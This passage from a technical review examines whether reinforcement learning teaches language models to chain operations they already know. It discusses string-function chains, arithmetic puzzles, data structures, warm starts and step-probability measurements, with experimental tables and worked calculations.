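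| Part of the response | Known or new |
|---|---|
| Start with the innermost function, func_2 | New |
| Remove the vowels: htoek → htk | Known |
| Go on to func_14 and apply it to htk | New |
| Double each letter: htk → hhttkk | Known |
| Go on to func_10 and apply it to hhttkk | New |
| Alternate the case: hhttkk → hHtTkK | Known |
| Give hHtTkK as the answer, not an earlier string | New |

The base model only alternated the case of the original string, giving "hToEk". It also attributed this operation to func_14 instead of func_10. The model trained on single functions removed the vowels and alternated the case but skipped the doubling, so it answered "hTk". The model trained on chains of two functions got the right answer after correcting its order of operations. It first doubled the letters of the original string, then worked through the chain again, starting with removing the vowels.

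These mistakes were typical. Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the responses to chains of three. For the base model, the rejection fine-tuned model and the model trained on single functions, more than half of the failures came from ignoring the composition, and over 35% came from misreading its structure. The model trained on chains of two never ignored the composition, and its most common failure was a mistake in applying a single function.

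The first stage may have caused part of the weakness that the second stage repaired. Llama's pretraining data presumably included many nested function calls in ordinary code, but the first stage then trained the model on responses that all ended after one function. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on individual shell commands answered about 70% of multi-step instructions with a single command. One round of training on two-command sequences mostly corrected the number of commands. If something similar happened to Llama, reinforcement learning partly removed a habit that fine-tuning had just created. That would weaken the case that composition was an entirely new skill. *Select and Improve* (2026) also reports a result in tension with that case, because reinforcement learning there did not teach composition from scratch.

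### A thousand samples from each model

Yuan and colleagues drew up to 1,024 samples per problem from the base model and the model trained on the mix of single functions and chains of two. On single functions and chains of two, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of samples grew, as Yue and colleagues had found on standard benchmarks. On longer chains, the lead grew. For chains of five, it rose from 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024. So on at least a quarter of the chains of five, the trained model found the answer and the base model did not. The base model's success probability on any one of those problems was therefore probably below about 0.3%.

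The trained model's success rate was very uneven across chains. If it had a 4% chance of solving each chain of five, it would solve practically all of them within 1,024 samples, but it solved only about 25% to 30%. It may have learned some functions much better than others. Some chains may also be easier than their length suggests, because they contain a function that happens to leave the string unchanged. When Shin and colleagues reused the task, they removed functions that rarely change their input and kept only chains in which every function affects the answer.

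The experiment contradicts the answer-level claim with a threshold when the cutoff corresponds to about a thousand samples. It also goes against the theorem with a minimum probability because of parameter sharing, as in the ten-step example. No rewarded response contained any of the test functions, yet correct responses that use them became much more likely. The base model already solved some chains of two, so training had successes to reinforce, and the improvement carried over to longer chains and other functions.

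The experiment doesn't affect the strict claim, because that claim excludes no response. It doesn't test the token-level claim with a threshold either, because it doesn't measure token probabilities, but the accuracies are compatible with that claim. The base model's accuracy was a fifth as high on chains of four functions as on chains of three, as would happen if it handled the additional function correctly one time in five. That wouldn't require any single token to have a probability below 0.01.

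Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for a pretrained language model on a more practical task, simplifying Boolean circuits. After GRPO, Qwen3-4B could find valid compressed solutions within 16 samples that it had rarely found within 1,024 samples before training. The rewriting steps it had learned to combine also worked with new variable names and on one type of problem that training had never required it to solve.

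### Transfer to an arithmetic puzzle

Training on string chains also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Yuan and colleagues taught some models the basic Countdown skills by rejection fine-tuning, but used only string problems for reinforcement learning. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training that included chains of two raised it to 35%. With four numbers, the chain-trained model solved about 6%, while the others solved almost none.

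A model that had practised string chains but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed the task completely. The transfer therefore depended on knowing the single steps of the new task. The transfer doesn't show that the model acquired a general method for composition, because a simpler habit, such as working through every part of a problem before answering, could also help on both tasks.

### Chains seen and not seen in training

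Accuracy on a chain can rise because the model has practised that chain or because it has become better at chaining in general. To separate these two causes, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the string task, using 24 of the functions and adding ten ways of passing results between steps. For instance, a third function might receive only the first step's output, or the first and second outputs joined together.

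Their models learned from complete worked chains in supervised training before reinforcement learning began, so the base model had already practised chaining. A test chain counts as unseen if that combination appeared in neither stage. These are the shares of problems solved when supervised training covered all the functions:

| Test chains | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Gain in percentage points |
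|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, two functions | 91% | 99% | 8 |
| Seen, three functions | 83% | 98% | 15 |
| Unseen, two functions | 30% | 67% | 37 |
| Unseen, three functions | 22% | 55% | 33 |

Reinforcement learning appears only to make an existing ability more reliable on familiar chains, but it more than doubles accuracy on unfamiliar ones. A benchmark made up mostly of problems like those in the earlier training data would therefore understate what reinforcement learning can change. However, the base model already solved 22% to 30% of the unseen chains at the first attempt, so a few samples would have been enough to solve many of them. These results are evidence of generalisation to new chains, but they do not by themselves show that a model has left its base model's threshold support.

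Kong and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning on single functions with reinforcement learning on chains of three. They trained the same supervised model for 300 steps each way, then tested both versions on unseen chains of four. Accuracy was 4.8% before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after training on single functions and 42.6% after training on chains. Training on single functions helped more than it had in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because this model had already learned something about chaining.

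In another test, Kong and colleagues removed eight functions from reinforcement learning but kept them in supervised training. Accuracy fell on chains containing those functions. Adding the functions back in isolation did not generalise well to deeper chains, whereas adding chains that used them largely restored accuracy. The ability to chain functions thus carries over only partly to functions missing from the reinforcement learning data. Yuan and colleagues found considerable transfer to such functions, but they did not test a model that had practised chaining them.

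Results on unseen chains were best when the two stages used entirely different chains, and worst when supervised training had already covered every chain used in reinforcement learning. Supervised training still had to include all the functions. When it left out four, accuracy on unseen chains of three functions after reinforcement learning was 36% instead of 55%, even though the reinforcement learning data included those four.

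### How often the model must already make the right choice

Kong and colleagues give a formal condition for reinforcement learning to strengthen a choice within a response, such as passing the second function's output to the third. Let p be the probability that the current model makes this choice. Let Δ be the success rate of responses that make it minus the success rate of those that don't. The choice is then more common among rewarded responses than among all responses, by

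p(1 − p)Δ / P(R = 1),

where P(R = 1) is the overall success rate. The policy gradient pushes towards the choice with a strength proportional to p(1 − p)Δ.

The condition requires p to be above zero and Δ to be positive. A softmax model always meets the first requirement, so the condition alone excludes very little. In practice, the size of the push matters. Suppose responses that make the right choice succeed half the time and all others fail. The push is then 0.045 if the model makes the right choice one time in ten, but only 0.0000005 if it does so one time in a million. The push is even smaller when a response needs several rare choices, because Δ for each one is small unless the model also gets the others right.

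### A chain that direct training never finds

Shin and colleagues tested a case where successes were too rare. They trained a small transformer with 14 million parameters on chains of one and two functions, covering all 21 functions in their library and all 441 ordered pairs. The model writes its response one character at a time, including the intermediate results. For func_13(func_4(func_15(func_15(func_2(bnqi))))), where the numbering differs from Yuan and colleagues', the correct response gives each function with its result and then a mark:

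| Function | Result | Mark that follows |
|---|---|---|
| func_2 | binq | vertical bar |
| func_15 | elqt | vertical bar |
| func_15 | hotw | vertical bar |
| func_4 | hOtW | vertical bar |
| func_13 | WhOt | arrow, then the answer WhOt |

A vertical bar means that another function follows, and an arrow introduces the final answer. Chains in the initial training had at most two functions, so an arrow always followed the second. On a chain of five, the model has to write a bar there instead, and again after the third and fourth functions, which never occurred in that training. Every operation in this response is known. The new choices are mainly to continue after the second function and to pick the right function each time.

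Trained with GRPO directly on chains of five functions, the model generated 80 million characters without a correct response. With no reward, there was no signal to change its weights, so in effect all the samples came from the initial model. If responses averaged 100 characters, it made about 800,000 attempts, which puts the average success probability below about four in a million.

The same model was good at the individual steps. When Shin and colleagues had it apply the five functions one at a time, feeding each answer into the next prompt, it got the whole chain right 77% of the time, which works out to about 95% accuracy per step. A success probability of four in a million works out to a geometric mean of about 8% per step, so the model was far less likely to take a correct step inside a chain than when prompted for that step alone.

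### What the warm start changes

Shin and colleagues used these step-by-step answers to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. For 512 training chains, a program prompted the model for one function at a time and joined the answers into a complete response in the usual format. The program never ran the functions or corrected the model. They then trained the model on these responses for 24 supervised updates and started GRPO from the resulting model.

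| Chain length | Reinforcement learning directly | After the warm start | Warm start, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | under 3%, even with twice the token budget | about 40% | about 50% |
| Five | 0%, with twice the token budget | – | 19.2% |

An illustration for chains of four shows how a few updates could have such a large effect. Suppose that each operation is right 95% of the time, and that the model continues correctly after the second and third functions with probability 0.01 each. A correct response then has probability

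0.95⁴ × 0.01² ≈ 0.00008.

GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt in these runs, so only about one group in 770 would contain a success. If the warm start raises the two continuation probabilities to 0.7 without improving any operation, the probability of a correct response becomes 0.95⁴ × 0.7², or about 0.40. Nearly every group then contains both successes and failures, and GRPO can learn from the difference. Raising the two continuation probabilities to 0.79 increases the probability of a correct response to about 0.51.

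The warm start can make this change because supervised training doesn't require the model to produce the right continuation itself. The joined response already contains the bar after the second function, so the update directly raises the bar's probability at that position. With policy gradient, the model would first have to sample a completely successful response.

This also helps explain why the warm-start responses don't all have to be correct. Of the responses for chains of five, 23% ended in the wrong string, but their bars and function names were in the right places. Such a response teaches the model a wrong result for some operation, but also teaches it to continue through the whole chain. The outcome reward can correct some of the operations later.

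When direct training does find successes, a warm start mainly makes training more efficient. Shin and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-2B write Python programs that apply three functions in sequence. Direct reinforcement learning reached 54.3%, and training with a warm start reached 55.6% while generating half as many tokens.

On string chains of four, most of the improvement came from the warm start, before reinforcement learning. The warm start made correct responses common by training the model on responses joined from pieces it had produced for other prompts. The theorems about on-policy training do not cover this step, because the model did not sample the joined responses itself. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from about 40% to 50%, a gain that was on average well within the threshold support of the warm-started model. Yuan and colleagues' model needed no warm start because it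 practised on chains of two, which it could sometimes solve from the start.

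## When knowing the steps was not enough

Practice on chains of two string functions taught a model to solve longer chains. In several other experiments, models could carry out every step of a chain and still gained little or nothing from reinforcement learning. Such a failure has three possible explanations:

- The model is unlikely to take the right next step after an unfamiliar prefix, even if it performs that step well in isolation.
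- Every step is likely, but there are so many of them that the whole chain is too rare to sample. Two hundred steps with probability 0.95 each all succeed about once in 28,500 attempts.
- The model does produce the whole chain now and then, but too rarely for the training run to reinforce it.

If a model takes each of five steps correctly with probability 0.9, it completes the whole chain 59% of the time. So if it almost never completes a five-step chain, at least one step must be unlikely at the point where it is needed.

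### Finite-field problems in several parts

*Select and Improve* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11. Each problem uses random names for the numbers, such as "e10" for 7. In an evaluation problem, the model has to find the result of a list of operations. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and has to find the starting number.

A composition problem joins several of these problems, and later parts use earlier answers. The researchers trained one model on supervised examples of single problems with two to five operations, and another on examples of both single problems and two-part compositions. They then trained both with GRPO on compositions of three to five parts. The model that had seen two-part compositions improved substantially on these longer problems, while the other did not improve at all.

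Length alone is unlikely to explain the failure. In the main experiments, supervised models solved about 80% of single problems. At that rate per part, a model that worked through the parts in order would solve 51% of three-part problems and 33% of five-part problems, giving it many correct solutions to learn from. The printed solutions suggest that the obstacle is moving from one part to the next. In supervised training without compositions, the final answer always came after the result was converted back into a symbol, but in a composition the model has to begin the next part at that point.

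The model probably did receive rewards. There are only 11 possible answers, so a random guess is right one time in 11, and 53% of groups of eight guesses contain at least one success. But rewarding a lucky guess reinforces whatever text came before it. If the model worked through a chain correctly once in 10,000 responses and guessed otherwise, it would be rewarded for about 900 lucky guesses for every real solution.

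The researchers describe their result as "in tension" with the string-function experiments of Yuan and colleagues. They call the phenomenon nuanced and conclude only that some composition in the supervised data appears essential in their setting. Two differences in design may explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of two, some of which their base model could already solve, while the shortest chains here had three parts. The answer here was also one of 11 symbols, which is much easier to guess than a transformed string.

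In the same study, reinforcement learning worked well on long single problems. One model had learned only to work backwards from the result, which suits inversion problems. The table shows its accuracy on inversion problems with six to nine operations:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on two to five operations | 25.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning on six to nine operations | 96.0% |

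The model already solved nearly all the shorter inversion problems. At a 99% success rate, 92% of groups of eight contain only successes, and those groups give GRPO nothing to learn from. The longer problems produced both successes and failures. An accuracy of 38.9% over seven or eight operations corresponds to about 88% per operation, so the model was likely to get any given step right but usually got at least one wrong.

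### Two operations on five digits

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) ruled out lucky guesses by rewarding a response only if every intermediate result was right. The task has two operations on a string of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, so 9 becomes 2. Each test problem applies two to four operations, including both F and G.

Three small models learned F and G separately and then performed each almost perfectly. None of them solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts per problem. Qu then trained these models with GRPO, along with versions that had also seen 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed chains. These are the success rates at the first attempt:

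| Model | Mixed chains in supervised training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% | 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% | 98.9% |

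Without mixed examples, each model failed all 9,600 test attempts, which puts its average success rate below about one in 3,200. Even if every problem had four operations, the geometric mean of the step probabilities would be at most 0.13. The same operations succeeded almost every time on their own, so these failures are strong evidence that the right next step was unlikely after the new prefix.

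Gemma learned to chain anyway. Qu checked Gemma's training logs and found that, before reinforcement learning, the model had solved six of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. A model with that rate would fail all 9,600 test attempts 64% of the time, so the test could not distinguish a model with a few successes to reinforce from one with practically none. For the two Qwen models, the true rate could be one in 100,000 or far lower.

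Isolated tests can also miss an ability. Qu trained other versions on F alone and then on 300 mixed chains, so G appeared only inside chains. These versions almost always failed when asked for G by itself, but they occasionally used it correctly within a chain. Reinforcement learning raised their success rates on chains from at most 0.5% to between 17% and 40%.

### Sequences of operations on data structures

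*Select and Improve* and Qu both used reinforcement learning on chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compares reinforcement learning on chains with reinforcement learning on single operations. The tasks use common data structures, such as lists, search trees and heaps. In a single-operation task, the model might insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, counting from zero. In a chain, it might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. GRPO rewarded only the final result.

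The researchers tested three kinds of chain, mainly with Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Chain | Effect of training on single operations | Effect of training on chains |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated insertions | Slight gain on chains | Gains on chains and single operations |
| Mixed insertions and deletions | Little or no gain on chains | Clear gain on chains; single operations about as good as after training on them |
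| Building a segment tree | Little gain; accuracy on chains soon near zero | Much better on chains, but a sharp fall with size |

A segment tree stores summaries, such as sums, for smaller and smaller parts of a list. To build one, the model has to split the list, process the parts separately and combine their results, so it needs results from much earlier in its response as well as the latest one.

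Training used lengths of 5 to 10, and tests went up to 30. Accuracy fell much faster with length on chains than on single operations. Longer problems are harder in two ways, because length sets both the starting size of the data structure and the number of operations. On mixed chains, the accuracy of the model trained on single operations stayed close to the base model's however often the task switched between insertion and deletion. The number of switches also grows with length, so a fall in accuracy with more switches could partly reflect length. The generator produced insertions 70% of the time, which gives about 4 switches in 10 operations and 12 in 30.

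Little or no gain on mixed chains suggests that training on single operations did not teach the transitions between them. But the collapse on segment trees could come from length alone. By the task's breakdown, a tree over n numbers takes 5n − 3 operations, or 47 for ten numbers and 147 for thirty. If each operation succeeds 95% of the time, the model completes 9% of the smaller trees and 0.05% of the larger ones, even though no single step is unlikely.

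Reinforcement learning on chains also improved performance on single operations. Kong and colleagues found the same with string functions, where training only on chains of three raised their model's accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points.

### Errors that single-step training does not reveal

The data-structure study explains this asymmetry with a bound on the failure rate. Let e be the error rate on single-operation training tasks. For each operation and input, take the average number of times it comes up in a chain that is correct so far, and divide by its share of the training tasks. If C is the largest of these ratios, then

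probability that a chain fails ≤ C × e.

If the training tasks perfectly match the situations in a chain of T steps, C equals T. With an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of ten-step chains then fail. But C can be much larger. Suppose one tree appears in every chain but in only one of 1,000 training tasks. A model that fails only on this tree has an error rate of 0.1% on single operations but fails every chain.

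A segment tree also requires the model to choose which operation to do next, because several can be ready at the same time. A task with one operation never requires that choice, so even perfect accuracy on single operations doesn't guarantee that the model will choose correctly.

Errors do not accumulate this way when we infer accuracy on single operations from accuracy on whole chains. The first step of a chain is a single operation, so if a wrong first step always ruins the result, a model that completes 90% of chains must get at least 90% of first steps right.

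The bound assumes that a model performs an operation equally reliably whether the operation appears alone or inside a longer task. In Qu's experiment, the intermediate results were ordinary five-digit strings, on which the models performed both operations almost perfectly. Unfamiliar inputs, which can explain some failures of composition, therefore don't explain this one. The bound would predict few failures, but the models failed every time.

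### An earlier case from mathematics

In *OMEGA*, an earlier paper from June 2025, Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 school and competition mathematics problems that exercised two skills separately. They then tested it on problems that needed both. In one setting, accuracy on rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%, and accuracy on pattern matching from 6% to 22%. On the combined problems, accuracy rose by about six points or less in most settings, and it did not rise at all when the problems combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots.

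Sun and colleagues suggested that the training overfits to patterns within each skill. They also found that the gain depended on which skills were paired. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing one skill in a pair with a related one reduced the gain substantially.

However, this is weak evidence about chains of known steps, because the tests deliberately required more than applying one skill after the other. In one published example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and the real roots of a polynomial. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer, x² + 1, has no real roots, so the model can't find it from the real roots of the two polynomials and needs an operation that neither training task contains.

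### Successes that teach the wrong chain

Even a chain that the model samples often can lose out to a wrong one. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a model that already knows a set of operations and has to learn which one to use at each position. Only the final result earns a reward. They define the task-advantage ratio of a choice as

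P(success if the model makes the choice) / P(success if it does not).

On average, training reinforces the choice if the ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio stays above 1 by a fixed margin for every correct choice and below 1 for every wrong one, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the chain length rather than exponentially.

This count leaves out the attempts needed to find successes. Barzilai and colleagues train only on successful responses and redraw each response until it succeeds. In the ten-step problem, that would take about ten billion attempts per success at the start. Their theorem concerns what a model learns once it has successes.

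Frequent successes can also carry almost no information about which steps are correct. In one example, the model reads a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to multiply a hidden selection of them. A wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time. If the model starts by choosing at random, the chance of a right answer after a correct choice at any one position is only 1 + 1/2^(d−1) times the chance after a wrong choice. With 20 numbers, that is an increase of about one part in 524,000. Lucky guesses in the finite-field task could hide the value of a correct step in a similar way.

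In another example, training moves in the wrong direction. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two tokens. The grader always accepts "1 1", but accepts "2 2" only when the prompt is 1. Suppose the model initially writes 1 with probability 0.3 at each position. Then "1 1" appears in 9% of samples, which is often enough to reinforce. But "2 2" appears in 49% of samples and is accepted half the time, so it earns more reward in total. Training converges to always writing "2 2", with a success rate of 50%. If the initial probability of writing 1 is above one third, training converges to "1 1" instead.

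### A measurement that separates the explanations

The probability of each correct step given a correct prefix distinguishes the three explanations. Success rates on whole chains cannot, and accuracy on isolated steps can overstate or understate these probabilities. If the task has one correct chain and the model cannot recover from mistakes, the chain's success rate is the product of the step probabilities.

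Qu proposes a closely related measurement called the handoff curve. The researcher supplies the first t steps of a verified solution and measures how often the model completes the rest. The success rate with t steps supplied, divided by the rate with t + 1 supplied, gives the probability that the model gets the next step right. Two hypothetical four-step chains show how the curve separates the causes. One has a single step with probability 0.01 and three with probability 0.95, while the other has four steps with a probability of about 0.30 each.

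| Correct steps supplied | One very unlikely step (the second) | Four moderately unlikely steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 90% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 30% |

Without help, both models complete the chain equally often. The jump in the middle column shows which step needs practice after its real prefix. The steady rise in the last column shows that the difficulty is spread over the whole chain. If a chain failed only because it was long, every step probability would be high and the curve would rise gently.

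Researchers can also use this approach to measure the probability of very rare chains. In the ten-step problem, direct sampling would take billions of attempts. A researcher could instead sample the next step 400 times at each of the ten correct prefixes, or 4,000 times in all, and estimate the chain's probability to within a factor of about 2.5. If the wording of a step is fixed, the researcher can read its probability directly from the softmax.

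Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the supplied prefixes must be correct. They gave models a table of numbers and told them at each turn which number to add to a running total, so the models did not have to choose the next step. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but after 15 turns it had fewer than half of the sequences completely right. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. At a constant 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. This is direct evidence that a model can be likely to get each step right and still have a low success rate on the whole sequence.

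Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the replacements were all correct, but made more mistakes when some were wrong. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. A fully correct chain contains no earlier errors, so the effect cannot make such chains rarer. But measuring step accuracy on a model's own flawed responses would underestimate how likely correct steps are after a correct prefix.

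The measurement is harder to interpret on realistic tasks. A problem may have many valid solutions, and a model may correct its mistakes, so the product for one reference solution can be far below the actual success rate. Prefixes written by a program may also differ in style from what the model would write. Asking the model to report every intermediate result can also change its behaviour, and in preliminary tests for the data-structure study, it lowered the accuracy of the final answers.

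The researcher also has to compare the chain's probability on the training prompts with the number of responses sampled during training, to find out whether successes are too rare to reinforce. At one success in 21,000, a run that samples 768 responses per update would produce a correct chain about once every 27 updates. If such successes occur and the step probabilities after correct prefixes rise, training is working, but slowly. If those probabilities stay flat or fall while the reward rises, the model is probably learning a shortcut instead of the chain.
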